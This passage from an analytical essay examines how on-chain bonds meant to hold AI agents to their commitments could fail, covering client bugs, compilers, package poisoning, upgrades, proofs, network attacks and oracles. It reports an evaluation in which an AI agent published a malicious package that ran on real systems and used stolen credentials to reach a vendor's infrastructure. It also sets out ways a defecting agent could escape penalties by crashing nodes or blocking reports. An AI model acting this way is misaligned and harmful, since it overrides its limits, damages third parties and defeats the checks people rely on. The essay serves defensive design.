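| Nimbus | 6.3% | 2% |
| Lodestar | 4.2% | Below 1% |
| **Execution** | | |
| Geth | 39.5% | 46% |
| Nethermind | 27.2% | 31% |
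| Reth | 14.6% | 4% |
| Besu | 11.5% | 17% |
| Erigon | 4.7% | 0% |

For consensus clients, the last column counts only slots whose proposer used that client alone. Another 36% of slots involved several clients, software that hides the client, or no request. Leaving out the slots with no request raises Lighthouse's figure to 45%, and counting every setup that might include Lighthouse raises it to 69%. The execution figures come from only 377 blocks, which proposers built themselves during the Prysm outage.

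According to Prysm's post-mortem, Lighthouse might have more than 56% of the network as a result of the outage. That figure came from a node count, and Data Always saw no meaningful rise in Lighthouse's use over the following two weeks. Either way, Lighthouse is well above one third, so a bug that crashed it everywhere would probably stop finality. Geth is also above one third. Neither appears to exceed two thirds on its own, which makes a finalized invalid block much less likely than in 2022 or 2024, unless several clients share an error as they did on Holesky.

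Bugs that could split the chain are not rare. *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists important bugs in eleven clients around that upgrade, including a calculation error in Geth. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-20289* (2025) records a potential consensus bug in Besu's code for elliptic curves, which underlie many cryptographic proofs. The bug could make Besu return a wrong result. Besu's share of the network was small, so the correct chain should have won if the bug had caused a split.

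### What AI agents find in client code

In July 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, described how its security team uses AI agents to look for such bugs. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) explains that some agents turn a piece of code into specific claims about what might break, and others try to prove each claim by making the real program fail. Further agents recheck the results and look for gaps, and a person makes the final decision.

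The one finding he names is CVE-2026-34219, a flaw in a Rust version of gossipsub, the software that spreads messages between nodes. A node can tell a neighbour to stop forwarding messages to it and to wait a set time before reconnecting. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34219* (2026), the entry in a US government database of software flaws, any connected peer could, without special permission, send a wait time close to the largest value the program can store. The program accepted the value, and a later routine calculation overflowed and crashed the node.

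The flaw let an attacker stop nodes but not steal anything or forge a vote. OSV's *GHSA-xqmp-fxgv-xvq5* (2026) rates it medium on one standard scale and high on a newer one. Neither rating accounts for client share. Lighthouse depends on the same family of networking software, so a remote crash there could affect more than a third of the stake. OSV's *GHSA-gc42-3jg7-rxr2* (2026), published twelve days before the advisory for CVE-2026-34219, described a crash involving the same waiting time. Anyone who read the earlier advisory had a good hint about where to look for another flaw.

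Baxevanis reports that most of the agents' candidate bugs were wrong, duplicates or out of scope, though he gives no rates. Some crashes occurred only in a version of the program built for testing, and others required an internal value that no real input could produce. When writing mathematical proofs, agents sometimes proved a statement that was true whatever the code did. They found almost nothing in heavily audited code.

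The agents were also poor at finding bugs that appear only after several steps, each valid by itself, in a particular order. The team instead asks them to suggest sequences for a conventional testing program to run. This weakness is somewhat reassuring, because an attack on enforcement may need such a sequence. But an attacker can use the same combination of agent and testing program, and the results predate the latest models.

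Other groups have had similar success. DL News' *AI-powered audit uncovers ‘high-severity’ bug in Ethereum software* reports that an AI tool from the security company Octane, working with a human researcher, found a flaw in Nethermind. A single malformed transaction could have made Nethermind validators miss their slots for as long as it stayed in the queue. Nethermind's developers fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it, and the Foundation paid a $50,000 reward. In a contest before Fusaka, Octane and the researcher submitted 17 issues, and client teams fixed 16. These claims come from the company, but the fixes and payments partly support them.

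CertiK, a company that sells security testing, found five flaws in Besu by overloading a private network. One let a single peer exhaust Besu's memory within seconds by announcing too many blocks. Another, which affects private networks that use a different voting system, let an outsider freeze a chain of four validators. A bond on a small private chain is therefore more exposed to this kind of bug than one on Ethereum, where Besu's share is too small for its failure to stop finality.

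### Attackers, defenders and the delay before a fix is installed

Client developers can search their code for flaws before they release it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. They also have to read every report that outsiders send. EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* reports that the team behind Teku, Consensys's Ethereum client, receives roughly 100 vulnerability reports in a typical year and that the number has risen sharply as AI has improved, though the article gives no exact figure for 2026. Consensys thinks the workload itself could cause mistakes.

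Dapplion writes in *Lighthouse Update #43* that AI-generated bug reports to Lighthouse's team of 13 rose sharply in 2026, and that enough of them are real to take up a meaningful share of development time. He still considers the effort worthwhile because the team fixes bugs before they reach the main network. An attacker has less to review, because it can discard any candidate exploit that fails on a private copy and needs only one that works. It could also send developers plausible false reports to slow them down.

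Developers patched the flaws described here, and none of these sources reports an attack that used them. However, the public record is biased in the defenders' favour, because an attacker who finds a flaw has no reason to publish it.

Publishing a fix gives attackers another opportunity, because client code is public and they can compare the old and new versions to find out what changed. Besu's developers released their fix on 27 July 2026 and held back the technical details until 14 August, which gave operators 18 days to upgrade. That delay hinders people who wait for the written explanation, but it may do little against an agent that can read the changed code. Many agents are already good at reproducing flaws that somebody else has found.

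The Prysm outage gives a rare measurement of how quickly operators respond. The team announced a workaround at 04:34 UTC. Operators only had to change one setting, without installing new software, and they were losing money every few minutes. Participation passed 80% after 11 minutes and 90% after about an hour and a half, but took more than two and a half hours to pass 95%. Operators will probably take much longer to install a routine security update, when nothing appears to be wrong.

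A bug in a popular client leaves the network exposed for longer. If half of the remaining unpatched operators installed a fix each week, the vulnerable share of the stake would fall below one third in about five days for a client that started with 55%, and in about three days for one with 45%. A client with 17% would start below that threshold. Faster updates shorten the exposure but leave less time for testing, and every release can introduce a new bug. Lighthouse issued three mandatory releases in four weeks in early 2026 to fix flaws in its networking software.

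An agent that wants to escape one penalty may be able to do so without a third of the stake, by targeting the node that its customer, its oracle or the only active detector relies on. That node stays vulnerable until its operator updates it. Crawlers can see which client a node runs, and so can an attacker. Running a second node on a different client and installing updates promptly are cheap precautions for anyone who expects to collect a bond.

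## Contract code, build tools and machine-checked proofs

Running several clients doesn't protect a bond against a mistake in the escrow contract, because every correct client carries out the mistake in the same way. Clients run bytecode, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from the contract's source code. The bytecode may call libraries written by other people, and an upgrade key may let somebody replace it. The blockchain's developers can also change what its instructions cost to run.

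### A library that a stranger deleted

In 2017 Parity offered a wallet contract for jointly controlled funds. To save on fees, each wallet contained only a short program that passed requests to one shared library, at an address nobody could change. The library was itself a working contract, and Parity had never run its set-up function. On 6 November a user ran that function, became the library's owner and then called a function that deleted it. The 587 wallets that depended on the library held about 513,774 ETH, and none of it has moved since.

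An agent whose bond is stuck in such a wallet has lost the money whether or not it keeps its promise, so the bond no longer gives it any reason to comply. Deleting the library would have the same effect on every other bond that relied on it. It would be a poor way to escape a penalty, because the defector wouldn't get its money back, but the customer would receive nothing either.

Supporters of a rescue proposed changing Ethereum's rules to restore the library. In April 2018, about 55% of a vote weighted by ETH holdings opposed the proposal, and developers never adopted it. The frozen money was roughly half a percent of all ETH, which suggests that a community may refuse to undo quite large losses.

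### A correct program and a faulty compiler

Contracts often have to guard against re-entrancy, in which the recipient of a payment calls the contract again before the contract has finished updating its records. Vyper, a language for writing contracts, lets programmers put several functions under one lock, so that nobody can call any of them while another is running. Three versions of its compiler, all released in 2021, mistakenly gave each function a separate lock. On 30 July 2023 attackers used this flaw to take about $70 million from pools on Curve, a trading platform, though they or others later returned part of it.

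The contracts' source code had the lock in the right places. Vyper's developers had corrected the compiler in late 2021, but the correction did not change bytecode already on the blockchain. Anyone can check a contract by recompiling its published source with the stated compiler version and comparing the result with the deployed bytecode. This usual check would also have missed the flaw, because the same faulty compiler produces the same faulty bytecode.

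### Trusting trust

The Vyper flaw was an accident, and a careful reader of the compiler's source could have found it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described a deliberate flaw that no source code would reveal. It takes three steps:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
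2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source once, then puts the clean source back.

From then on, anyone who uses the compromised compiler to build a new one from the clean source gets another compromised compiler. The attacker could target an escrow contract in the same way, by having the compiler add an instruction that pays the deposit to a chosen address.

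David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final file matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, everything in the suspect compiler comes from its source, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same hidden code. The test works only if builds always give identical output, and it wouldn't have found Vyper's mistake, which was in the source.

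Unlike Thompson's login program, an escrow contract has short, public bytecode, so a customer can have a person or an AI agent examine it directly before accepting the bond.

### Poisoned packages

Attackers rarely need a method as elaborate as Thompson's, because modern build tools download much of their code from public package repositories. A malicious package on the machine that builds an escrow contract could alter the contract's bytecode or steal the key used to deploy it.

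SC Media describes two waves of self-propagating malware that hit such packages in May and June 2026. The first, Mini Shai-Hulud, compromised more than 170 packages with a total of over 518 million downloads. That total probably reflects the packages' popularity rather than the number of infected machines. OpenAI confirmed that the malware had reached two employees' devices and stolen a limited amount of credential material, and the company replaced certificates as a result. The second wave, Miasma, put back doors in 32 of Red Hat's cloud-services packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. The malware also exploited configuration files for AI coding assistants, giving it more chances to run on a developer's machine.

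An AI agent caused a third incident during an evaluation, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 found set-up instructions naming a package that didn't exist. The agent published a malicious package to PyPI, Python's public package repository, and it ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One was a security scanner, whose credentials the agent used to get into a security vendor's infrastructure. The agent was pursuing a test goal and had no bond to escape, but a defector could use the same route to reach whoever maintains its escrow.

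A rule against installing packages less than a day old would have blocked this one, because PyPI removed it within a day. The rule would also delay urgent security fixes by a day, so maintainers need a way to make exceptions, and an attacker may try to pass off a malicious package as an urgent fix.

### Who can replace the contract?

Many contracts hold funds at a permanent address but run code from a second contract, which the holder of an upgrade key can replace. This lets developers fix mistakes, but it also lets a thief with the key replace a sound escrow with one that returns every deposit. The transaction that Bybit's signers approved in 2025 similarly replaced the code that controlled their wallet.

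An upgrade made in good faith can be just as damaging. In August 2022, thieves took $190 million from Nomad, a bridge between blockchains, after a routine upgrade made it accept messages without proof that they were genuine. According to SigIntZero's *2026 Software Security Report* (2026), only 18.6% of the critical contract matched the code auditors had reviewed.

SigIntZero, which sells audits, also reports that audited applications made up 20% of the 100 largest breaches between 2014 and 2024 and 10.8% of the money lost. These figures don't establish its conclusion that audits greatly reduce losses, because they leave out contracts that weren't breached. If a fifth of comparable contracts had audits, audited contracts suffered large breaches about as often as the rest. Individual cases are more informative. Six firms carried out ten audits of Euler Finance, a lending platform, before it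 lost $197 million, and only one of the ten covered the function that the attacker used. At three smaller projects, insiders abused administrative powers that the auditors had noticed and listed as merely informational.

A compulsory delay before each upgrade gives customers time to react. If a defector steals the key and proposes new code, a seven-day delay protects the bond as long as the customer notices and can complete a seizure within the week. The delay also applies to repairs, so a publicly known flaw stays unpatched for at least seven days. Developers can instead give up the key, which removes the risk of a bad upgrade but also prevents them from fixing any bugs in the contract.

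### When the blockchain changes under the contract

A contract that nobody can alter still depends on the blockchain's rules. Each instruction on Ethereum uses gas, a unit of computing work that the sender pays for, and a transaction that runs out of gas fails. The Glamsterdam upgrade would be the first since 2021 to raise the gas charged for creating and reading stored data. The increase is meant to let the network handle about three times as much work per block.

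The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) replayed past transactions under the new gas charges. Most were unaffected, and most of those that failed needed only a higher gas limit. A small group failed even with a much higher limit, typically because the contract contained a fixed gas allowance or its logic depended on how much gas was left. The report also lists transactions signed in advance with a fixed gas limit. A signed seizure order that a customer holds as security could stop working.

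Replaying old transactions shows what would happen to ordinary users, but it can't show an attack that nobody has had a reason to try. The security company ChainSecurity described such an attack in October 2026, and BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum zieht die Notbremse* explains it. Some contracts catch a failed step and carry on. Their developers relied on too little gas being left to record the failure, so that the whole transaction would be undone. Under the new gas charges, enough gas could remain to record the failure and make it permanent.

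Suppose an escrow pays the customer in one step and marks the claim as settled in the next, even if the payment failed. A defecting agent could submit the customer's claim with slightly too little gas for the payment to succeed. Today the escrow would run out of gas before closing the claim, and the customer could try again. Under the new charges, the escrow might close the claim without having paid.

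Creating a new storage entry takes 22,100 gas now but could take 110,020 in some conditions. A contract that sets aside 30,000 gas to record a seizure would then reject a valid one.

Developers called off the Glamsterdam upgrade's test on the Hoodi test network on 22 October, four days before it was due to start, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements*. The upgrade had already been running on another test network, Sepolia, since 6 October. At first ChainSecurity had demonstrated only the mechanism. By 6 November it had found a few projects that would be vulnerable, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Research & Development* blog. One developer warned that up to 200,000 contracts might be exposed, but iProUP's *Ethereum frena pruebas de Glamsterdam por riesgos en contratos inteligentes ya desplegados* notes that the Foundation hasn't confirmed this number.

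Nobody lost money, because outside reviewers had months of public testing and found the problem before the upgrade reached the main network. That is partly reassuring, but a long-term bond needs somebody to repeat this kind of review before every upgrade, including for escrows whose authors are no longer involved.

### What a formal proof establishes

Formal verification covers every way a program can behave, within a mathematical model of the program, whereas testing and auditing examine only some. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and construct a proof that the program always meets it. A small separate program, the proof checker, then confirms every step.

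Choosing the specification is difficult. Many contract specifications focus on preventing theft, for example by requiring that no money leaves without authorization. A contract that never pays anyone meets that requirement, but it would also never penalize a defector. The sensor escrow's specification must also state that the customer always receives 10 ETH if a valid report is submitted before the deadline with enough gas.

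The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. Its original proof, finished in 2009, shows that the C code does what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years. Later work extended the result to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler on those processors.

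The seL4 team publishes what the proof takes for granted, and each assumption has a rough counterpart in an escrow contract.

| What seL4's proof assumes | Counterpart for an escrow contract |
|---|---|
| The processor behaves as documented | Clients run the bytecode correctly, and gas charges stay within the limits the proof allows for |
| The boot code leaves the system in a correct starting state | Somebody set up the contract and its libraries properly |
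| Hand-written assembly code and cache handling are correct | Low-level code outside the model does what the model says |
| Devices can't write to protected memory unchecked | No upgrade key can replace the code |
| Leaks through timing are outside the proof | The report reaches a block before the deadline |

The assumption about the starting state would have mattered in two of the failures above. Parity never initialized its library, and Nomad's upgrade gave its contract a bad starting value. A proof that assumed a correctly initialized contract could have been valid and still missed both problems.

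Baxevanis describes a related problem, drawing on the Ethereum Foundation's bug searches. For much verified code, he writes, the proof covers a model, "and the deployed bytecode is only assumed to match it". More of his agents' findings held up in such code than in mature, heavily audited code, though he gives no numbers and the verified code may have had less scrutiny of other kinds. His finding is a reason to prove things about the bytecode where possible, not to skip the proof.

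### What has been proved about Ethereum

In 2020 the company Runtime Verification proved that the compiled bytecode of Ethereum's deposit contract, which receives every validator's stake, correctly maintains its record of deposits. The work uncovered several bugs, some of them in the compiler for Vyper, the contract's original language, and the developers rewrote the contract in another language. A proof about the source code alone would have missed the compiler's bugs.

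Other proofs concern the rules rather than the programs that apply them. Runtime Verification also produced a machine-checked proof of accountable safety, which means that if two conflicting blocks become final, validators holding at least a third of the stake can be shown to have broken the rules. A team at Consensys proved that Ethereum's reference rules for validators were free of errors such as arithmetic overflow, and found several mistakes while doing so. Neither proof covers Lighthouse, Prysm or the other clients that validators run, which are much larger and change every few weeks.

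AI could greatly reduce the work of producing such proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, where whoever writes the proof has to supply more of it. Models have improved a great deal since then. But the researchers supplied the specifications, which a bond's designer would have to get right.

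A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the danger with a machine-written proof is that it proves the wrong statement. Baxevanis found that agents produce empty or too-weak theorems as quickly and confidently as useful ones, and concludes that checks on them have to be automatic. One possible check is to break the contract on purpose, for instance by deleting the line that pays the customer, and see whether the proof still passes. If it does, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the customer is paid.

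### Succinct proofs and their bugs

Formal verification establishes in advance how a program will behave, while a succinct proof shows that one particular run was correct. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the run. For example, an oracle could submit a succinct proof that it had processed a month of sensor readings correctly, and an escrow contract could check that proof instead of processing the readings again.

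To make such a proof possible, engineers translate the program into a large set of equations called a circuit. A prover shows that it has values that satisfy every equation, and a verifier, often itself a contract, checks the proof. Allen and colleagues say forgery has a negligible chance of success under standard cryptographic assumptions, but this applies to a correctly built system, because a missing equation can allow a valid proof of a false result.

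Suppose a circuit must show that an account holding 10 ETH can cover a withdrawal. It computes the balance after the withdrawal and should require that balance to be zero or more. Circuits do arithmetic modulo a large prime number p, so numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. A withdrawal of 15 then gives

$$10 - 15 \equiv p - 5 \pmod p$$

which looks like an enormous positive balance. The circuit needs an extra condition that the result is a number of ordinary size, below 2<sup>64</sup> for example. If the engineer forgets it, anyone can prove that the overdrawn account is in credit.

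Missing conditions are the most common known flaw. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues examined 141 vulnerabilities in succinct proof systems for a 2024 survey. Nearly all the vulnerabilities in circuits came from missing conditions. In 2019 the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides who paid whom, found that a library they used calculated a value without constraining it. Anyone could have used this flaw to withdraw deposits they had never made. The developers used it to move customers' money to safety.

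Mistakes also occur outside the circuit. Zcash, a currency with private payments, ran from 2016 to 2018 on a proof system whose published design contained an error that allowed undetectable counterfeiting. Specialists had reviewed the design for years before a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash noticed the error. In April 2025 Solana's developers repaired a verifier for confidential transfers. It was supposed to derive an unpredictable challenge from everything the prover had already committed to, but it left some values out, so a dishonest prover could choose them afterwards to fit the challenge. Neither team found evidence that anyone had exploited its flaw, though Zcash's private payments make exploitation hard to rule out.

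A flaw like these can let someone forge either outcome of a bond. An agent could falsely prove that it had done the work and collect its deposit, and the escrow would record nothing unusual.

Ethereum's developers hope eventually to let validators check a succinct proof of each block instead of running every transaction. MPost's *Ethereum Foundation Details zkEVM Advances And Roadmap For 2026* (2025) reports that the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds in a year. Security had lagged behind speed because many of the systems relied on unproven mathematical conjectures, some of which recent research had undermined. The Ethereum Foundation set targets of 100-bit provable security by the end of May 2026 and 128-bit by the end of the year. Forging a proof would take about 2<sup>100</sup> steps at the first level and 2<sup>128</sup> at the second, which is 268 million times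 as many.

The Foundation planned to begin full formal verification once the designs had settled, because a proof about a circuit loses its value when engineers change the circuit. Some of that work has started. In 2025 the companies Succinct and Nethermind reported machine-checked proofs that the equations for the core instructions in the SP1 Hypercube system match the official description of the processor it imitates. Those proofs don't cover the rest of the system, such as the verifier or the compiler that prepares programs for it.

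AI may also weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the cryptography. In November 2026 the Ethereum Foundation called AI a more urgent risk to its cryptography than quantum computers, because models have begun to improve on algorithms that had gone unimproved for decades. It wants future designs to use the most conservative assumptions available, and it chose Keccak-256, the hash function Ethereum has used since its launch, over newer functions that are faster to prove but less thoroughly studied.

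Better circuits and stronger mathematics make an outcome harder to forge, but they don't oblige anyone to produce a proof. If the escrow seizes an agent's bond only on proof of misconduct, and the agent holds the data needed to construct that proof, the agent can keep its bond by withholding the data.

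## Networks and oracles

A defecting agent may be able to stop other people's evidence against it from arriving. Detectors, oracles and customers learn of offences and report them over the internet. An attacker can cut those connections to block a forfeiture, or send false data through them to trigger an unjustified one.

### Surrounding a node with false peers

A blockchain node gets its information about the blockchain from its peers, the other nodes it exchanges messages with. In an eclipse attack, an attacker takes over all of a node's connections and so controls what the node sees and which of its messages reach other nodes. *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Heilman, Kendler and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker with enough internet addresses could do this to a Bitcoin node and then pay the victim with money the attacker had also spent elsewhere.

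An attacker gains little by controlling only a few of a node's peers, because one honest peer can deliver the evidence. If a node picks k peers at random from its address book and the attacker controls a share f of the entries, the chance that the attacker controls every pick is f<sup>k</sup>. An Ethereum execution client makes up to 16 outgoing connections, so an attacker with half of the entries would capture all 16 about once in 65,000 attempts. An attacker with 90% of the entries would succeed about 19% of the time.

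Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network*, found a way to improve those odds. Each node accepts a limited number of incoming connections, and more than 80% of the public nodes they probed had room for ten or fewer. If an attacker fills the remaining places across the network, a newly started node finds hardly any honest peers with room for it. On Sepolia, a test network, 200 attacking nodes took two hours to fill about 90% of the nodes that had room. In trials that assumed the attacker also controlled half of an official list of peers, filling the free places raised the success rate for capturing a node's outgoing connections from 8 in 20 to 19 in 20.

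Shi and colleagues estimate that the whole attack needs 304 internet addresses on Sepolia and 720 on Ethereum's main network. Addresses are cheap, but getting onto half of the official list would take about 100 days. The 95% success rate is for outgoing connections only, and was measured on a test network with the poisoned list simulated and some of the target's protections switched off. The attacker must also capture the incoming connections, which worked in only 24 of 40 trials on the main network. When the paper appeared, Ethereum's developers had acknowledged the problem but not released a final fix.

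The attack depends on the target restarting, which drops its connections. Geth's developers released 56 versions in the 32 months after September 2022, so an operator who installs every update gives an attacker nearly two opportunities a month. An attacker who could crash the execution client remotely, as the gossipsub flaw made possible for some other software, could choose when it restarts.

An attack that isolates an Ethereum node's execution client affects only half of the node. Execution clients pass on transactions, while consensus clients use a separate network for blocks, votes and evidence of slashing offences. A detector looking for double votes would therefore continue to receive them. An oracle that submits its report through the isolated client is more vulnerable, because the report reaches only the attacker's nodes, which can discard it. New blocks would still arrive, so an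 operator who checks them for the report can notice that it is missing and use another node. Without that check, the oracle would miss its deadline.

### Diverting internet routes

Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach. BGP itself doesn't check these announcements, so a network that announces somebody else's addresses can receive their traffic. Apostolaki, Zohar and Vanbever (2016), in *Hijacking Bitcoin*, tried this on their own Bitcoin nodes and diverted all the traffic in under 90 seconds. They calculated that false announcements for fewer than 100 blocks of addresses could cut off up to 47% of Bitcoin's mining power.

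An attacker can also delay the blocks a node receives without disconnecting it. A Bitcoin node that had asked one peer for a block waited 20 minutes before asking another. An attacker could use up those 20 minutes by altering a few messages in transit, while the connection appeared to work normally. Intercepting half of a node's connections left it without the latest block about 60% of the time.

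These measurements are about a decade old, from when Bitcoin traffic was unencrypted. Encryption stops an attacker from altering messages undetected, but Apostolaki and colleagues note that whoever controls the route can still discard them. Many providers now check whether a network may announce a given block of addresses. This helps, but a carefully forged route can pass the check. In August 2022, thieves diverted traffic meant for the website of Celer Bridge, a service for moving funds between blockchains, and took about $235,000 from its users.

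Ending a diversion takes time because people have to find the false announcement and persuade other network operators to reject it. Apostolaki and colleagues cite incidents that lasted two, three and nine hours.

### Outages and shared hosting

An attacker who can't redirect a machine's traffic can instead launch a denial-of-service attack, flooding the machine with requests. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024) describes how an attacker who has linked validators to their internet addresses could disconnect each proposer just before its turn. If every attempt succeeded, the chain would stop. The paper calls that improbable, since large staking pools probably have strong defences, but says that disconnecting even one proposer in ten would cause significant delays.

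As in the Prysm outage, those delays would barely help a defector, because evidence would enter a block only about a second later. A defector could far more easily silence the one oracle or detector that has the evidence than silence every proposer for 27 hours.

A hosting company's failure could take many machines offline at once. The Block's *Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US* reports that nodes cluster at three hosting companies, Hetzner, AWS and OVH. According to Four Pillars' *Is Ethereum Really a World Computer*, Hetzner hosts 6.5% of all validators and OVH 5.1%, while more than 10% run on home internet connections in the United States. If Hetzner and OVH failed together, about 12% of validators would go offline, well short of the third that would stop finality. Cambridge's Alexander Neumuller cautions that nobody knows how many validators run behind each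 node. If the validators at one company hold much more stake than average, its failure would be more dangerous than these percentages suggest.

Hosting concentration is a more immediate problem for the services around the chain. In October 2025, an AWS failure interrupted Infura, a widely used RPC provider, while Ethereum continued to produce blocks. An escrow on a chain with hundreds of thousands of validators can still depend on a customer, an oracle and an RPC node that all rent machines in the same cloud region.

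### Why deadlines reward delay

A temporary attack on the chain can be enough for a defector to save its bond permanently, because it only has to keep a true report out until the deadline. Theft is harder in this respect, since the false payment has to stay in the chain for good.

In the sensor escrow, if a failure lasts longer than an hour, the oracle has to report it before the month ends. If the agent lets the sensors fail at 21:30 on the last evening, the failure reaches one hour at 22:30, which leaves 90 minutes for the report to get into a block. A two-hour route diversion would delay the report past the deadline. If the sensors failed on the tenth instead, the attacker would need to block the oracle's reports for about three weeks.

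A deadline for claims that coincides with the end of the job encourages the agent to defect late. The remedy is a separate period for claims after the work ends. Assuming an outage costs the attacker $1,000 an hour, blocking the report costs $1,500 with the original deadline and about $170,000 with seven extra days. Keeping 10 ETH in escrow for the extra week costs an honest agent about 0.01 ETH at 5% a year.

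A longer claims period works best against attacks that take more resources the longer they last, such as flooding a connection. It does less against an intruder who has changed the oracle's software, because an unnoticed change takes almost no resources to leave in place. The customer also has to use the extra time to compare the escrow's record with the sensor readings and ask why no report has arrived.

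Several defectors can share the cost of an outage. If 100 agents have bonds that depend on the same oracle and deadline, each could pay $1,700 towards the $170,000 attack. Giving the bonds different deadlines would make this harder to organize.

If the customer can extend the deadline whenever the network seems to be under attack, a dishonest customer could hold an honest agent's bond indefinitely, because the contract can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary quiet day.

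### How one false report released $292 million

The theft from KelpDAO on 18 April 2026 combined false data with an outage. Mandiant and CrowdStrike, the two security companies that investigated, attributed the attack to North Korea. The thieves robbed a bridge that worked much like an escrow that relies on an oracle, although no bonded AI agent was involved.

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ETH its customers have deposited. To let people use rsETH on other blockchains, it locked the original tokens in a contract on Ethereum and issued copies elsewhere. When somebody destroyed a copy, the contract released an original. The contract couldn't read the other blockchains, so it relied on messages sent through LayerZero, a system that connects blockchains. A service called a verifier had to confirm each message by reading the other blockchain through RPC nodes. KelpDAO's bridge required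 confirmation from only one verifier, which LayerZero Labs ran.

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) dates the break-in to 6 March, when an attacker tricked one of the company's developers into downloading malicious code. The attacker stole the developer's login sessions and used them from 30 March to explore LayerZero's cloud systems. Between 16 and 18 April, the attacker tampered with two of LayerZero's own RPC nodes, which ran on separate clusters in different regions.

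The altered nodes gave correct answers to LayerZero's monitoring tools and false ones to the verifier. Checking the nodes more often would not have revealed the fraud, because every check came from a computer that received correct answers. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) adds that the public service for looking up transactions also received correct answers.

The verifier also consulted an outside RPC provider, which the attacker hadn't compromised. At 16:30 UTC on 18 April, the attacker flooded that provider with traffic. LayerZero's software treated the failure as an ordinary outage and switched to the only nodes still responding, the two altered ones. At 17:35 the verifier confirmed a message describing a transaction nobody had made, and KelpDAO's contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

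OAK Research's *KelpDAO Hack* (2026) reports that the false message claimed somebody had destroyed the tokens on the Unichain blockchain. Unichain numbers its messages consecutively, and its counter stood at 307 when Ethereum accepted message 308, so anyone who compared the two public records could have spotted the forgery. KelpDAO paused its contracts about 46 minutes after the theft, in time to stop the attacker from taking another 40,000 rsETH, worth nearly $100 million.

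Much of the system worked as its designers intended. Nobody stole the verifier's signing keys, and the contract correctly checked that the signature was genuine. The verifier was also required to wait until a transaction was safely settled, but the altered nodes supplied a false history showing that the transaction had settled. The verifier then used its real keys to approve a false transaction, as Bybit's human signers had.

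Any bond would face the tradeoff behind the verifier's switch to the surviving nodes. LayerZero had designed its verifier to keep running through an outage, which protected it against blocking but exposed it to forgery. A verifier that stops whenever one source disappears is much harder to deceive, but a defector could then stop a legitimate seizure by flooding a single RPC provider. According to OAK Research, the attacker compromised two of three sources, so even a rule requiring two of the three to agree would have accepted the false message. LayerZero now requires agreement among several sources that differ in provider, hosting and location, and these differences matter more than the number of sources.

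### Who chose a single verifier?

LayerZero blamed KelpDAO in its first account, published the day after the theft. It called the incident "a direct consequence of their single-DVN setup" (DVN is LayerZero's abbreviation for a verifier) and said it had advised KelpDAO to use more than one verifier.

KelpDAO replied that the single verifier was LayerZero's own default and that LayerZero's staff had approved it. yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* reports KelpDAO's evidence, which included screenshots of messages and public data showing that about 47% of 2,665 active LayerZero contracts had the same one-verifier minimum. OAK Research puts the share at about 32%, but the arrangement was common by either figure. Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup It Blamed* adds KelpDAO's claim that the two companies had reviewed the setup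 in eight meetings over about two and a half years.

On 8 May LayerZero (2026) apologized for its communications and conceded that it had "made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. In its full report ten days later, LayerZero said that KelpDAO had previously required two verifiers and had reduced the number to one. If that is right, KelpDAO chose the single-verifier setup rather than just leaving a default in place, though its staff may still have believed that LayerZero approved of it.

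KelpDAO had at least one independent warning. In February 2025, the development company BGD Labs pointed out the danger of a single verifier when Aave, a lending platform, was considering accepting rsETH as collateral on two more blockchains. OAK Research thinks KelpDAO and LayerZero share the blame, since LayerZero warned against single verifiers in a checklist but its sample code set up only one. I find that persuasive because the break-in happened on LayerZero's systems, and KelpDAO's configuration made that one break-in enough for the attack to succeed.

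The dispute matters for bonds because nobody clearly had the job of checking the whole arrangement. OpenZeppelin, a company that sells security reviews, argues that auditing the contracts wouldn't have helped, because audits usually leave out how a project configures outside services. The company obviously has an interest in selling broader reviews, but its point holds here. Before relying on an agent's bond, a customer can read the number of required verifiers from the blockchain, and should check again later because somebody may reduce that number.

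LayerZero now refuses to act as a sole verifier, and in May it was moving its defaults to five required verifiers where possible and at least three elsewhere. Requiring every verifier to approve a message makes forgery harder, but it also lets an attacker block a true message by silencing any one of them.

### Prices, web pages and disputed facts

Oracles differ in what they report, and so in how an attacker can corrupt them.

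| What the oracle reports | How to forge a report | How to block one |
|---|---|---|
| A market price | Move the market, or corrupt enough reporters | Silence enough reporters |
| The contents of a web page | Control the website, or defeat the proof of where the data came from | Take the website offline |
| The answer to a disputed question | Control or persuade enough voters | Keep the vote from starting or reaching a result |

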